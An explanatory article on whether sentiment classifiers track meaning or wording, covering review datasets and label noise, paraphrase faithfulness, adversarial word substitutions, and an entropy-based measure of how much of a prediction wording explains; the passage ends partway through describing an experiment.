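# Does a sentiment classifier depend on what a text means or on how it is worded?

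## What a sentiment classifier does and what it learns from

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts texts by the opinion they express. It assigns each text, such as a product review or a social media post, to a class, usually positive or negative. Companies use sentiment classifiers to follow what customers write about them, and social scientists use them to measure attitudes in collections of text too large for anyone to read.

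A restaurant guest might write, "The food was great and we never had to wait." Another might use the same words in a different order, "We never had to wait and the food was great." A third might write, "I could not fault a single dish, and nobody kept us waiting." The three guests report much the same opinion, so a classifier that responded only to meaning would treat their reviews alike. A program that looks for words of praise would find "great" in the first two reviews but no praise in the third, and it might well count "fault" as criticism.

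### From text to label

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. They first compute a score $s_k$ for every class $k$ and then turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$, a score of 2 for positive and 0 for negative gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, so a change of wording can lower that probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. The constant $T$ corrects the raw probabilities, which are often too high for the predicted class. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (Wang, Gales and Raina, 2024) sets $T$ so that the average top probability equals the share of correct answers. In the example, raising $T$ to 2 lowers the probability of positive from 0.88 to 0.73, and the label stays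 positive.

Accuracy is the share of test texts for which the predicted label matches the label in the dataset. Researchers usually set aside part of a collection of texts for testing and train the model on the rest. The kind of text in that collection is the model's training distribution. Accuracy on the test set shows how well the model will do on more text of the same kind, but not whether it tracks meaning or matches words. People who like a film mostly describe it in positive words, so both methods give the same label on nearly every review. Only texts on which the methods give different labels could show which one the model uses, and an ordinary test set contains few of these and does not mark them.

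Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built very large datasets from Yelp and Amazon reviews and tested several models on them. One model only counts how often each of 50,000 common words occurs, so it has no information about word order. It mislabelled 7.76% of the Yelp test reviews and 9.60% of the Amazon ones. The best neural network in the comparison mislabelled 4.93% of the Amazon reviews. A classifier can therefore be more than 90% accurate even if it cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good".

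### The datasets and the source of their labels

Much of the research on sentiment classifiers uses six datasets. Wang and colleagues computed the average word counts below from samples of 500 texts.

| Dataset | Texts | Average words | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews | 226 | author's rating: 4 or less out of 10 is negative, 7 or more is positive |
| Yelp | reviews of local businesses | 133 | author's stars: 1–2 negative, 4–5 positive |
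| Amazon | product reviews | 74 | author's stars: 1–2 negative, 4–5 positive |
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | 20 | readers' judgments |
| TweetEval | tweets | 17 (emotion task) | annotators' judgments |
| Financial PhraseBank | sentences from financial news | one sentence each | judgments of annotators with a background in finance |

All three review datasets leave out middling ratings, which makes the task easier than sorting the full range of reviews. Zhang and colleagues dropped three-star Amazon reviews because some are not clearly positive or negative, as they note in an earlier version of their work, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015). (Their description of the Yelp data counts three and four stars as positive, which is probably a slip.) In the IMDb dataset, no film appears in both the training and the test half, so a model gains no significant advantage from memorising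 words that occur only in reviews of one film, according to the accompanying notes by Maas, Daly and colleagues, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (2011). Both halves still come from the same website and share the same writing habits.

The sentence datasets differ more than the table shows. SST-2 is the positive/negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which annotators judged every phrase in each sentence as well as the whole sentence. TweetEval combines seven tasks. One is sentiment classification (positive, negative or neutral), but the average length of 17 words comes from a different task, which sorts tweets into joy, sadness, optimism and anger. In Financial PhraseBank, "positive" means good news for an investor, so a sentence reporting that profits rose counts as positive even though it expresses no opinion.

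If a classifier is supposed to depend on meaning, it matters a good deal whether its labels come from the author or from a reader. A star rating records what the author felt, and the text may state only part of that. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) includes an IMDb review that calls a film a disappointment and concludes that "the form was good, but the content pretty horrible". The review is labeled positive, so its author must have given the film at least 7 out of 10.

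Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 1,310 of the 25,000 IMDb test reviews as having doubtful labels, and showed each one to five crowd workers. For 725 of them, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. Chong and colleagues noticed that some workers in this kind of check spend implausibly little time on the text, and they repeated it with stricter controls. This time 541 reviews failed, or about 2.2%. A majority agreed on a different label for 183 of those, and the workers were divided on the other 358. The true rate could be somewhat higher, since nobody rechecked the reviews that the algorithm had passed.

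In *Fault of Our Stars*, Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026) compared stars with text in 16,156 reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions and found a much larger share of mismatches, 18.6%. However, a classifier judged the texts, and it was right on only 83% of 300 hand-labelled reviews, so its own mistakes could account for much of the mismatch. Nearly nine in ten of the mismatches also involve the neutral class, for instance a glowing text with three stars. Reversals (praise with one or two stars, criticism with four or five) make up 11% of the mismatches, or about 2% of all the reviews. That 2% is the relevant figure for datasets without a neutral class, and it is close to the one for IMDb.

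Star ratings and review text disagree partly because of rating habits. *Boost Phrase-level Polarity Labelling with Review-level Sentiment Classification* (2015) reports that many users give four stars whatever they write. Mixed opinions also contribute. *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017) found that, among roughly 160,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, those whose score and text disagreed tended to combine good and bad points. Either way, training on stars rewards a model for using anything in the text that goes with a high rating. If guests who mention an anniversary tend to give five stars, the word "anniversary" helps to predict the label, even though it doesn't describe the hotel.

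Annotators see only the text, so their labels cannot reflect opinions that the writer left out. They also disagree with one another. In *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020), five people labelled the sentence "The only downside was service was a little slow", and three called it mixed while two called it negative. Such sentences may have no single correct label for a classifier to predict.

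### Four kinds of classifier

The oldest approach uses a list of words, each with a score. A well-known example is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed for social media. Ten people rated each of some 9,000 words, slang terms and emoticons from −4 to +4, and about 7,500 were kept: "great" scores 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The program combines the scores of the listed words in a text into a number between −1 and 1, which is not a probability. It also applies five rules that a plain list lacks. Exclamation marks, capitals and words like "extremely" adjust the strength of a score; the part of a sentence after "but" counts for more than the part before it; and a negation within the three preceding words reverses a score. VADER therefore takes some account of word order, over very short distances. It can handle "I could not fault a single dish" only if "fault" is on the list,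 because the negation rule needs a score to reverse.

Models that count words, usually called bag-of-words models, replace the ratings with weights learned from labelled examples. Their input is a tally of the words in the text, ignoring their order. The restaurant review and its reordered version contain the same ten words, so they have the same tally and must get the same output. The review with "fault" has an entirely different tally, and the output for it depends on the training data. If guests write "fault" mostly when they could not find one, the word may even acquire a positive weight, and the model will get the label right without representing what "not" does.

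The study that established this approach for sentiment is by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?* They took 700 positive and 700 negative film reviews, with labels from the reviewers' own ratings, so that guessing would score 50%. Two computer science students each wrote down words that they thought would give a review away, such as "dazzling" and "awful". Counting those words gave accuracies of 58% and 64%, largely because many reviews contained none of them. A list of fourteen items that the researchers chose after a look at the data reached 69%, and it included "still" and the question mark, which hardly anyone would have thought of as expressing an opinion. ("Still" turns up in grudging praise, the question mark in sentences asking what the director was thinking.)

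Learned weights did much better. Pang and colleagues tried three learning methods that used only which of 16,165 words occur in a review, and these scored between 80.4% and 82.9%. Adding pairs of neighbouring words did not improve the scores, and marking the words that follow a negation made a negligible difference. Using only adjectives worked less well than using the same number of the most frequent words of any kind. In the same year, Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* had tested a method that needs no labelled examples. It scored phrases by how much more strongly they are associated with "excellent" than with "poor", and reached 66% on film reviews and 84% on car reviews.

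Most of the information needed to guess a film reviewer's rating is in which words appear, and many of the useful words don't state the opinion. But the word models got roughly one review in five or six wrong, while the same methods had exceeded 90% accuracy on some categories when sorting texts by topic. Pang and colleagues noticed that many reviews set up an expectation and then thwart it, listing everything that should have made the film brilliant before saying that it fails. Relying on word counts would presumably give the wrong rating for such reviews.

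Fine-tuned encoders can in principle do better on such reviews. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa is a neural network that engineers first train to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. The network computes a representation of each word that depends on all the others, then combines these into a single representation of the whole text. A small final layer uses this to produce the class scores. The model can therefore use word order and distant context, but it may not do so, since training rewards only the right label.

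The extra information clearly helps on short texts with finer classes. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained BERT and a bag-of-words model on six sentence datasets, each with at least three classes, and BERT's accuracy was about 12.6 points higher on average. There is less room for improvement on long reviews with two classes. Wang and colleagues measured 91.0% accuracy for a RoBERTa model on 500 Amazon reviews, barely above the 90.4% implied by the 2015 word counter's error rate. The comparison is unfair to RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned only on film reviews, while the word counter had learned from 3.6 million Amazon reviews. Still, the two accuracies show little about how either model gets its answers.

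Potts and colleagues looked for texts that are rare in ordinary test sets. They trained RoBERTa on five sentiment datasets, and it recognised positive and negative Yelp reviews well. They then searched eight million Yelp reviews, prioritising sentences from one-star reviews that the model called positive and sentences from five-star reviews that it called negative. Five people labelled each sentence, and the researchers assembled a test set on which the model did no better than chance. Because they selected the sentences to be hard for the model, the result doesn't measure how often it fails in general. It does show that customers write such sentences unprompted, on a website that supplied part of the training data.

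A prompted language model needs no training on the dataset. The user gives a general-purpose model an instruction, perhaps a few labelled examples, and the text, and the model generates the name of a class. It can use the whole text and whatever it learned from training on other text, but it may give an answer that isn't one of the classes offered. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, asked a model to classify the phrase "press the delete key" as positive or negative, and it answered "neutral". When they asked it to list clues before deciding, it answered negative, because deleting removes something. They also found that prompted models performed worse than fine-tuned ones unless they used a more elaborate prompt, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

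All four kinds remain in use in 2026. Word lists and word counts are used mainly where speed matters or where researchers want to inspect every step, and as a baseline for other models. Fine-tuned encoders are still commonly used to label large collections cheaply, and prompted language models suit people who have no labelled examples. Many users of encoders no longer do the fine-tuning themselves. Abaiyan and colleagues compared four versions of RoBERTa for their tourism reviews and picked one that others had prepared for tweets. It reached 83% accuracy, against 73% and 78% for two versions they had fine-tuned on 700 of their own reviews. The model that labelled their 16,156 reviews had therefore been trained on text quite unlike them.

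## Meaning, wording and what a faithful rewording must keep

A researcher can test whether a classifier responds to meaning by rewording a text, running the classifier on both versions and comparing the outputs. The test only works if both versions have the same semantic content, which is what the writer says, including any evaluation. A rewording, or paraphrase, should therefore change only the wording, which is the choice of words and sentence structure.

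People use the word "paraphrase" loosely. Macbeth, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *A Broader Range for 'Meaning the Same Thing'*, list definitions that range from "the same semantic content" to "almost the same information". They also took 208 pairs of news sentences that annotators of a standard collection had marked as paraphrases, and asked people to rate them on a finer scale. The raters found only 30.8% of the pairs completely equivalent. Another 45.6% differed in unimportant details, and nearly a quarter differed in something important. Even the unimportant details can matter for sentiment, because a word that hardly matters in a news report can express the whole opinion in a review. For example, "The waiter finally brought our food" is a complaint only because of the word "finally".

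### Facts, evaluation and strength

A rewording can change the facts the writer states, the writer's evaluation, or the strength of that evaluation. Near-synonyms can differ in one of these without differing in the others.

"Cheap" and "inexpensive" both describe a low price, but "cheap" can also imply poor quality. Travellers are happy to find cheap flights, but a guest who writes that the furniture looked cheap is complaining. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" is harmless when describing the flights, but it removes the criticism of the furniture.

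"Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe exactly the same spending habits, but "thrifty" expresses approval and "stingy" disapproval. Replacing "thrifty" with "stingy" reverses the evaluation without changing the facts, so a classifier that changes its label from positive to negative is correct.

"Not bad" is positive, but less so than "good". Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *“Not” in the brain and behavior*, discuss an experiment that Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) report in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. It found that people first interpret a negated adjective as if the negation were absent, then move towards the opposite meaning without quite reaching it. A classifier that gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 for "the food was good" and 0.80 for "the food was not bad" may be reflecting that difference correctly. Labelling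 the second sentence negative would be a mistake. A test that compares only labels will miss the change in strength, and a test that compares probabilities may count a correct response to it as dependence on wording.

### Evaluation carried by word choice

In a manuscript of 1897, the German logician Gottlob Frege compared "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night". He held that the two sentences express the same thought, so if one is true, the other is too. Frege called the difference between them colouring, as Sander (2019) explains in *Two misconstruals of Frege’s theory of colouring*. Someone who says "cur" conveys contempt without asserting it.

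When we assess a sentiment classifier, semantic content has to include more than the conditions under which a sentence is true. It must also include attitudes such as the contempt in "cur", because a sentiment classifier is meant to detect them. If semantic content were only what Frege called the thought, "cur" would differ from "dog" only in wording, and a classifier that reacted to the difference would be depending on wording.

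This helps only if readers can agree on what a word like "cur" conveys. The philosopher Michael Dummett read Frege as holding that colouring consists of private mental images, which no two people could compare. On that view, it would be hard to say whether a rewording had kept the colouring or a classifier had got it wrong. Sander argues that Dummett misread Frege, and that linguistic convention ties the contempt to the word. Competent English speakers know that "cur" is an insult, whatever they picture when they hear it.

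Sander also separates colourings that a speaker uses to communicate something, such as "cur", "but" and "unfortunately", from those that a speaker does not, such as the passive voice or the choice between "tu" and "vous" in French. This gives a rough guide for rewording. Turning an active sentence into a passive one should normally leave the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "cur" with "dog" may change it. Informal words need some care, because some are unfavourable, like "nag" for "horse", while others are merely informal, like "dad" for "father". A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning*, lists both pairs, along with "alcohol" and "booze", and notes that the choice can signal respect, intimacy, approval or formality.

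Words like "damn" pose another problem for rewording because they express a feeling without describing anything. In *The expressive dimension* (2007), the linguist Christopher Potts treats this feeling as a separate dimension of meaning and observes that speakers struggle to put it into other words. If so, anyone rewording "the damn waiter ignored us" must keep "damn", use another expletive or lose some of the anger. *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) objects that people also struggle to paraphrase "the" and "but", so the difficulty is a poor sign of expressive meaning. Even if that objection is right, "damn" remains hard to replace.

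Potts's original theory did not allow a single word to both describe something and express an attitude toward it. "Cur" seems to do both, and Gutzmann (2011) argues in *Expressive modifiers & mixed expressives* that such words exist. A rival account, *Expressive presuppositions*, does without the extra dimension of meaning and treats the attitude as something the speaker takes for granted. Reviewers often use such words, as when they call a hotel a dump or a café a gem. On any of these accounts, replacing "dump" with "hotel" removes the reviewer's opinion of the building.

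### What a changed prediction can show

In any rewording test, a changed prediction is therefore an error if the rewording keeps the text's evaluation, but may be correct if the rewording alters it.

Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2021), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, offer a notation that makes this precise. Let $a$ be a text, $t(a)$ its rewording and $p$ a property such as sentiment. The rewording preserves the property if

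$$p(a) = p(t(a))$$

Let $f(a)$ be the label that a two-class classifier predicts for text $a$. If $p(a) = p(t(a))$ but $f(a) \neq f(t(a))$, exactly one of the two predictions is wrong. If the wrong one is for the original text, the rewording has corrected a mistake. If $p(a) \neq p(t(a))$, a changed prediction can be right for both texts, but an unchanged prediction must be wrong for one of them. A count of changed labels therefore includes some correct responses and misses some errors.

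The number of label changes still gives a lower bound on the classifier's errors if the researcher knows how often rewording alters the true class. Suppose the classifier's label changes for a share $r$ of the texts, and the true class changes for a share $v$. At most $v$ of the label changes can fall on texts whose true class changed, so at least $r - v$ must be errors involving faithful rewordings. If $r$ is 10% and $v$ is 4%, the classifier made such errors on at least 6% of the texts. If $v$ is 10% or more, the number of label changes doesn't prove that it made any.

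Some researchers avoid the problem by excluding evaluation from a text's content, but this makes matters worse, because changing a sentence's polarity changes what the writer claims. The result is a different statement on the same topic, not a rewording. Research on style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its content, commonly treats sentiment as a style, alongside formality. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) describes a system that approximates content by the words that bear no sentiment. By that definition, "the soup was delicious" and "the soup was disgusting" have the same content, even though they make opposing claims about the soup.

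Changing a text's formality can also change what it conveys, even though formality seems easier to separate from content. The survey's example rewrites the formal "Please, let us know of your needs" as the informal "What do you want?", which many customers would find rude.

### How people judge word substitutions

Much of the early evidence on rewording came from adversarial examples, texts made by programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked the output of two well-known programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on film and business reviews. Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" the two versions were, but two sentences can seem similar because they share most of their words. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the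 changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed 4 as the minimum for a valid example, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

One of TextFooler's rewordings turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which is defensible because the meaning changed too. Rewordings fail to preserve meaning partly because of how the program searches for them. If it keeps trying substitutes until the label changes, it tends to select the ones that stray furthest from the original meaning.

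Morris and colleagues then tightened the program's limits on how far a substitute could differ from the original. The average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the success rate against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points on each review dataset. One example that survived the tighter limits was a sentence advising people to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. The classifier labelled it negative but switched to positive when "film" became "films", which is a real error because the advice is still to skip.

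*BERT is Robust!* (2021) extends the criticism to programs that use a language model to propose words for a gap in the sentence. People tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. A word can fit the gap and still change the meaning, as "terrible" does when it replaces "great" in "the food was great".

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people replace single words in a text until a classifier erred. The results were no more natural, and preserved sentiment no better, than those of the best algorithms. Making such replacements without disturbing anything else seems to be difficult for people as well as algorithms, so better software might not fully solve the problem.

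*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports contrary evidence. Crowd workers labelled the sentiment of 100 IMDb reviews and their altered versions, and their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered ones. The studies used different programs and also measured different things. A bad synonym changes the meaning of its sentence, but the reader of a review of more than 200 words can usually still tell whether the writer liked the film. A test of sentiment classification requires only that the overall opinion stay the same. Low ratings for meaning therefore overstate the problem for long reviews, though probably not for single sentences, where one word may express the whole opinion.

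### What language models change when they rewrite

Language models now write most paraphrases for such tests. They rewrite whole sentences fluently, so they rarely produce nonsense like the sappy motorbike, but the changes in meaning they do make are harder to notice.

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini more than 23,000 sentences, all containing expressions chosen to cover slurs and other sensitive language. They asked the model to paraphrase each sentence but did not ask it to tone anything down. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes, without knowing which were which.

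| Class of the original | Paraphrases that stayed in the class |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

More than half of the taboo sentences came out as merely informal. Annotator disagreement must explain some of the movement, but random disagreement would move about as many sentences up the scale as down, and far more moved down.

Sensitivity is different from sentiment: a diner can swear with delight, and a paraphrase that drops the swearing may keep the praise. The derogatory sentences are more relevant to sentiment, since an insult is an evaluation, and 58.9% of them became informal or polite. If language models soften angry reviews in the same way, a classifier that becomes less sure of the negative label will be responding to a real difference between the texts. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may soften text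 less.

An older paraphrasing model shows the same tendency. Bianchi and colleagues ran it on tweets from a hate speech dataset, and a classifier then labeled far fewer of them as hateful. In one case the model had deleted the word "Savage" from a slur against Indians. By contrast, when they translated Spanish tweets into English, the predicted numbers of positive and negative tweets barely changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because individual tweets could have changed labels in both directions without affecting the totals.

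Models also change how sure the writer sounds when they paraphrase a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether the expressed certainty had shifted. By that measure, certainty shifted in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically one and a half to two times as often. Repeated paraphrasing can add to the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

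These rates depend on a subtle judgement. The 129 people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another, although the judging model matched their average better than a typical individual did. A shift in certainty rarely reverses an opinion, but it does change the opinion's strength. A customer who writes that a charger "may be faulty" is complaining less firmly than one who writes that it "is faulty".

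Asking the model to be careful helps only a little. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the certainty, the share of distorted scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Most of the errors remained, but most of the bias disappeared because upward and downward shifts became about equally common. Wang and colleagues measure the effect of wording using paraphrases at several reading levels, which a language model also wrote and which could contain similar shifts.

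### Why a high similarity score is not enough

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of paraphrases, so researchers usually filter them with an automatic similarity score. A common one is BERTScore. It takes BERT's representation of each token (a word or part of a word), which is a list of numbers called a vector, and looks for the best match in the other text. If the original has vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and the rewording has $v_1, \dots, v_m$, the score $F$ is

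$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ. $P$ is low if the rewording adds material to the original, and $R$ is low if the rewording leaves some of it out.

The averaging gives every token the same weight, including the one that carries the opinion. Suppose someone replaces one word in a twenty-token sentence, the new word has a cosine of 0.6 with the old one, and the other nineteen tokens match perfectly. The score is $(19 + 0.6)/20 = 0.98$, whether the change was from "film" to "movie" or from "great" to "awful". In practice, the neighbouring vectors would also shift slightly. Opposites may not have a low cosine, because they occur in much the same contexts. TextFooler and GeneticAttack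 use word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push opposites apart.

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, looked for such cases among paraphrases of true and false news about COVID-19. They ran a sentiment model on each original and its paraphrase and computed the shift

$$S = (p_o - n_o) - (p_r - n_r)$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the positive and negative scores, $o$ marks the original and $r$ the rewording. Each bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the shift can exceed 1 in either direction only if one text is positive on balance and the other negative. This happened for 0.45% of the GPT paraphrases. For 6.86% the shift exceeded 0.5, which could mean a reversal or just a large change in strength. A substantial number of the texts with shifted sentiment had high BERTScores.

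The true rate of reversals could be higher than these figures suggest, because neither threshold catches a change from slightly positive to slightly negative. It could also be lower, because the sentiment model is a classifier too, and some of the shifts may be its own errors on the new wording. Using one classifier to check rewordings for a test of another is somewhat circular, and only human judgments of the rewordings can avoid that.

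In *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences*, Llinas and Chrisochoides (2026) measured both similarity of meaning and sentiment, so the two can be compared directly. They had two language models rewrite 1,025 synthetic financial sentences to make them easier for a grammar-based program to process. They scored the rewrites with MeaningBERT, which estimates how much of the meaning survives, and used the financial sentiment classifier FinBERT to check whether each rewrite still matched the original label.

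| Model | Instruction | Mean MeaningBERT score | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | compress | 65.0 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | simplify the structure | 69.5 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | split into short sentences | 90.3 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | compress | 62.1 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | simplify the structure | 68.1 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | split into short sentences | 91.0 | 89% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, splitting scored about 21 points higher than simplifying on similarity and 2 points lower on sentiment. Every figure in the last column includes FinBERT's own errors, so the rewriting did not necessarily change the sentiment of 11% to 19% of the sentences. Labels can also agree when the rewriting has weakened the sentiment. One simplified sentence kept only "well" from the statement that the stock market "has been performing exceptionally well".

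Similarity scores can also rule out faithful rewordings that share few words with the original. Macbeth and colleagues generated 432 sentences that all express one idea, that John died because he could not breathe. Among the pairs with the least vocabulary in common, people rated 94.1% completely equivalent, but a BERT model trained to recognise paraphrases identified only 61.7% as such. The study covered only one idea. If similarity scores behave this way more generally, a strict threshold removes faithful rewordings that change many words along with the unfaithful ones, which makes the test easier for the classifier. When Morris and colleagues tightened their limits, the share of words that the program changed in film review sentences fell from 19% to 11%, so some of the classifier's apparent gain in robustness may reflect smaller changes.

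## The share of a prediction that wording accounts for

A classifier may give nearly the same probabilities for every reworded version of a review, or its probabilities may swing from one class to the other. Wang and colleagues proposed summarizing these differences across many reviews in a single number, here called the wording share. It is the fraction of the information a text gives about the classifier's output that comes from the choice of words, once the meaning is fixed. For a RoBERTa model, they found a share of about 6% on film reviews and about 19% on single sentences from film reviews.

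### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome has probability $p$, its surprise is $-\ln p$, which is zero for a certain outcome and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_k P(k)\ln P(k)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For two classes, it is highest when both are equally likely, where it equals $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. If a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.9, the entropy of its output is 0.325 nats, and at 0.99 it is 0.056 nats.

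Now imagine that the classifier draws a class at random, using its own probabilities, and call the result $Y$. Someone who knows only that the text comes from a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews is almost maximally uncertain about $Y$. Showing them the text, $X$, reduces their uncertainty to the entropy of the classifier's output for that text. The average of this remaining entropy over all texts is $H(Y|X)$, and the reduction is the mutual information between text and output:

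$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

Mutual information measures how strongly a classifier's output depends on the text. It is zero for a classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.5, and 0.693 for one that is certain about every text and uses both labels equally often. The formula doesn't include the correct labels, so the second classifier reaches 0.693 even if it is always wrong.

### Dividing the information between meaning and wording

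Let $S$ be the semantic content of the text. Someone who learns $S$ without seeing the text might know that a guest liked the food and didn't have to wait, but not how the guest put it. Their uncertainty about $Y$ falls from $H(Y)$ to $H(Y|S)$, so meaning contributes

$$I(Y;S) = H(Y) - H(Y|S)$$

Seeing the actual words then lowers the uncertainty further, from $H(Y|S)$ to $H(Y|X)$. The classifier's only input is the text, so anyone who has the text learns nothing more about $Y$ from $S$. The second reduction is the contribution of wording:

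$$I(Y;X|S) = H(Y|S) - H(Y|X)$$

When the two lines are added, $H(Y|S)$ cancels, which leaves the decomposition that Wang and colleagues use:

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S)$$

The wording share is $I(Y;X|S)$ divided by $I(Y;X)$. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) describes the split of entropy behind this ratio as a basic result of information theory. Researchers commonly use the split to separate a model's uncertainty by source.

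Nobody can observe $S$ directly, so Wang and colleagues let a set of paraphrases stand in for it. Suppose there are $n$ texts with $m$ rewordings each, and let $p_{ij}$ be the classifier's probabilities for rewording $j$ of text $i$. Then the three entropies are approximately

$$H(Y) \approx H\Big(\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\Big), \quad H(Y|S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j p_{ij}\Big), \quad H(Y|X) \approx \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} H(p_{ij})$$

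The two estimates differ only in when the averaging happens. For $H(Y|S)$, one averages the probabilities over all rewordings of a text and then takes the entropy, while for $H(Y|X)$, one takes the entropy of the probabilities for each rewording and then averages. If every rewording gets the same probabilities, the two results are equal and wording contributes nothing. The more the probabilities differ between rewordings, the more the entropy of the average exceeds the average entropy, and the larger the contribution of wording.

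Using only a few rewordings makes the estimate of the wording term too low, because a small sample varies less around its own average than around the true one. When the variation is small, seven random rewordings capture about six sevenths of the wording term, so a measured share of 6% would correspond to a true share of about 7%.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a classifier reads two texts, each worded in two ways. It gives the positive class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two wordings of the first text, and 0.1 and 0.3 for the two wordings of the second. The average over all four is 0.5, so $H(Y)$ is 0.693 nats. The averages for the two texts are 0.8 and 0.2, each with an entropy of 0.500. The four separate outputs have an average entropy of 0.468. Wording therefore contributes $0.500 - 0.468 = 0.032$ nats out of a total of $0.693 - 0.468 = 0.225$, or about 14%. The classifier still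 labels both wordings of the first text positive and both wordings of the second negative, so rewording changes neither text's label.

Another example has twenty texts, again with two rewordings each. The classifier gives both rewordings 0.99 for nine texts and 0.01 for another nine. For each of the remaining two, it gives one rewording 0.95 and the other 0.05. Wording contributes a lot for these two texts, because their scores average 0.5, the score of a completely undecided classifier. But the contribution of wording is an average over all twenty texts, and it is zero for the other eighteen.

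| Rounded to three decimals, in nats | Two texts, small shifts | Twenty texts, two reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before anything is known | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Entropy once the meaning is known | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Entropy once the text is known | 0.468 | 0.070 |
| Contribution of meaning | 0.193 | 0.573 |
| Contribution of wording | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Wording share | 14% | 8% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 10% |

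The flip rate is the fraction of texts whose predicted label changes after rewording. In this comparison, no texts flip in the set with the higher wording share, while a tenth flip in the set with the lower share. This can happen because the wording share reflects every change in the probabilities, including changes that leave the label the same. The flip rate matters most to a company that uses only the labels. If the company uses the probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a human reader, small shifts matter too.

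### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Wang and colleagues calibrated the classifier's probabilities with the constant $T$ in the softmax formula, because the amounts of information would otherwise have no absolute meaning. Calibration does not change the labels, so it does not affect the flip rate, but it can change the wording share considerably.

Suppose the classifier's scores in the examples above were twice as large. In the first example, 0.9 and 0.7 would become 0.988 and 0.845. The total information would roughly double, from 0.225 to 0.444 nats, but wording's contribution would rise only from 0.032 to 0.039, so the wording share would fall from 14% to 9%. In the second example, the share would rise from 8% to 10%. Without calibration, a researcher therefore could not tell whether the measured share was too high or too low.

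### What Wang and colleagues measured

The experiment used 500 texts from each of five datasets. The limit of 500 came from the budget for generating paraphrases with ChatGPT 3.5. To get a wide range of wordings, the researchers asked for versions at different reading levels, defined by the Flesch reading-ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

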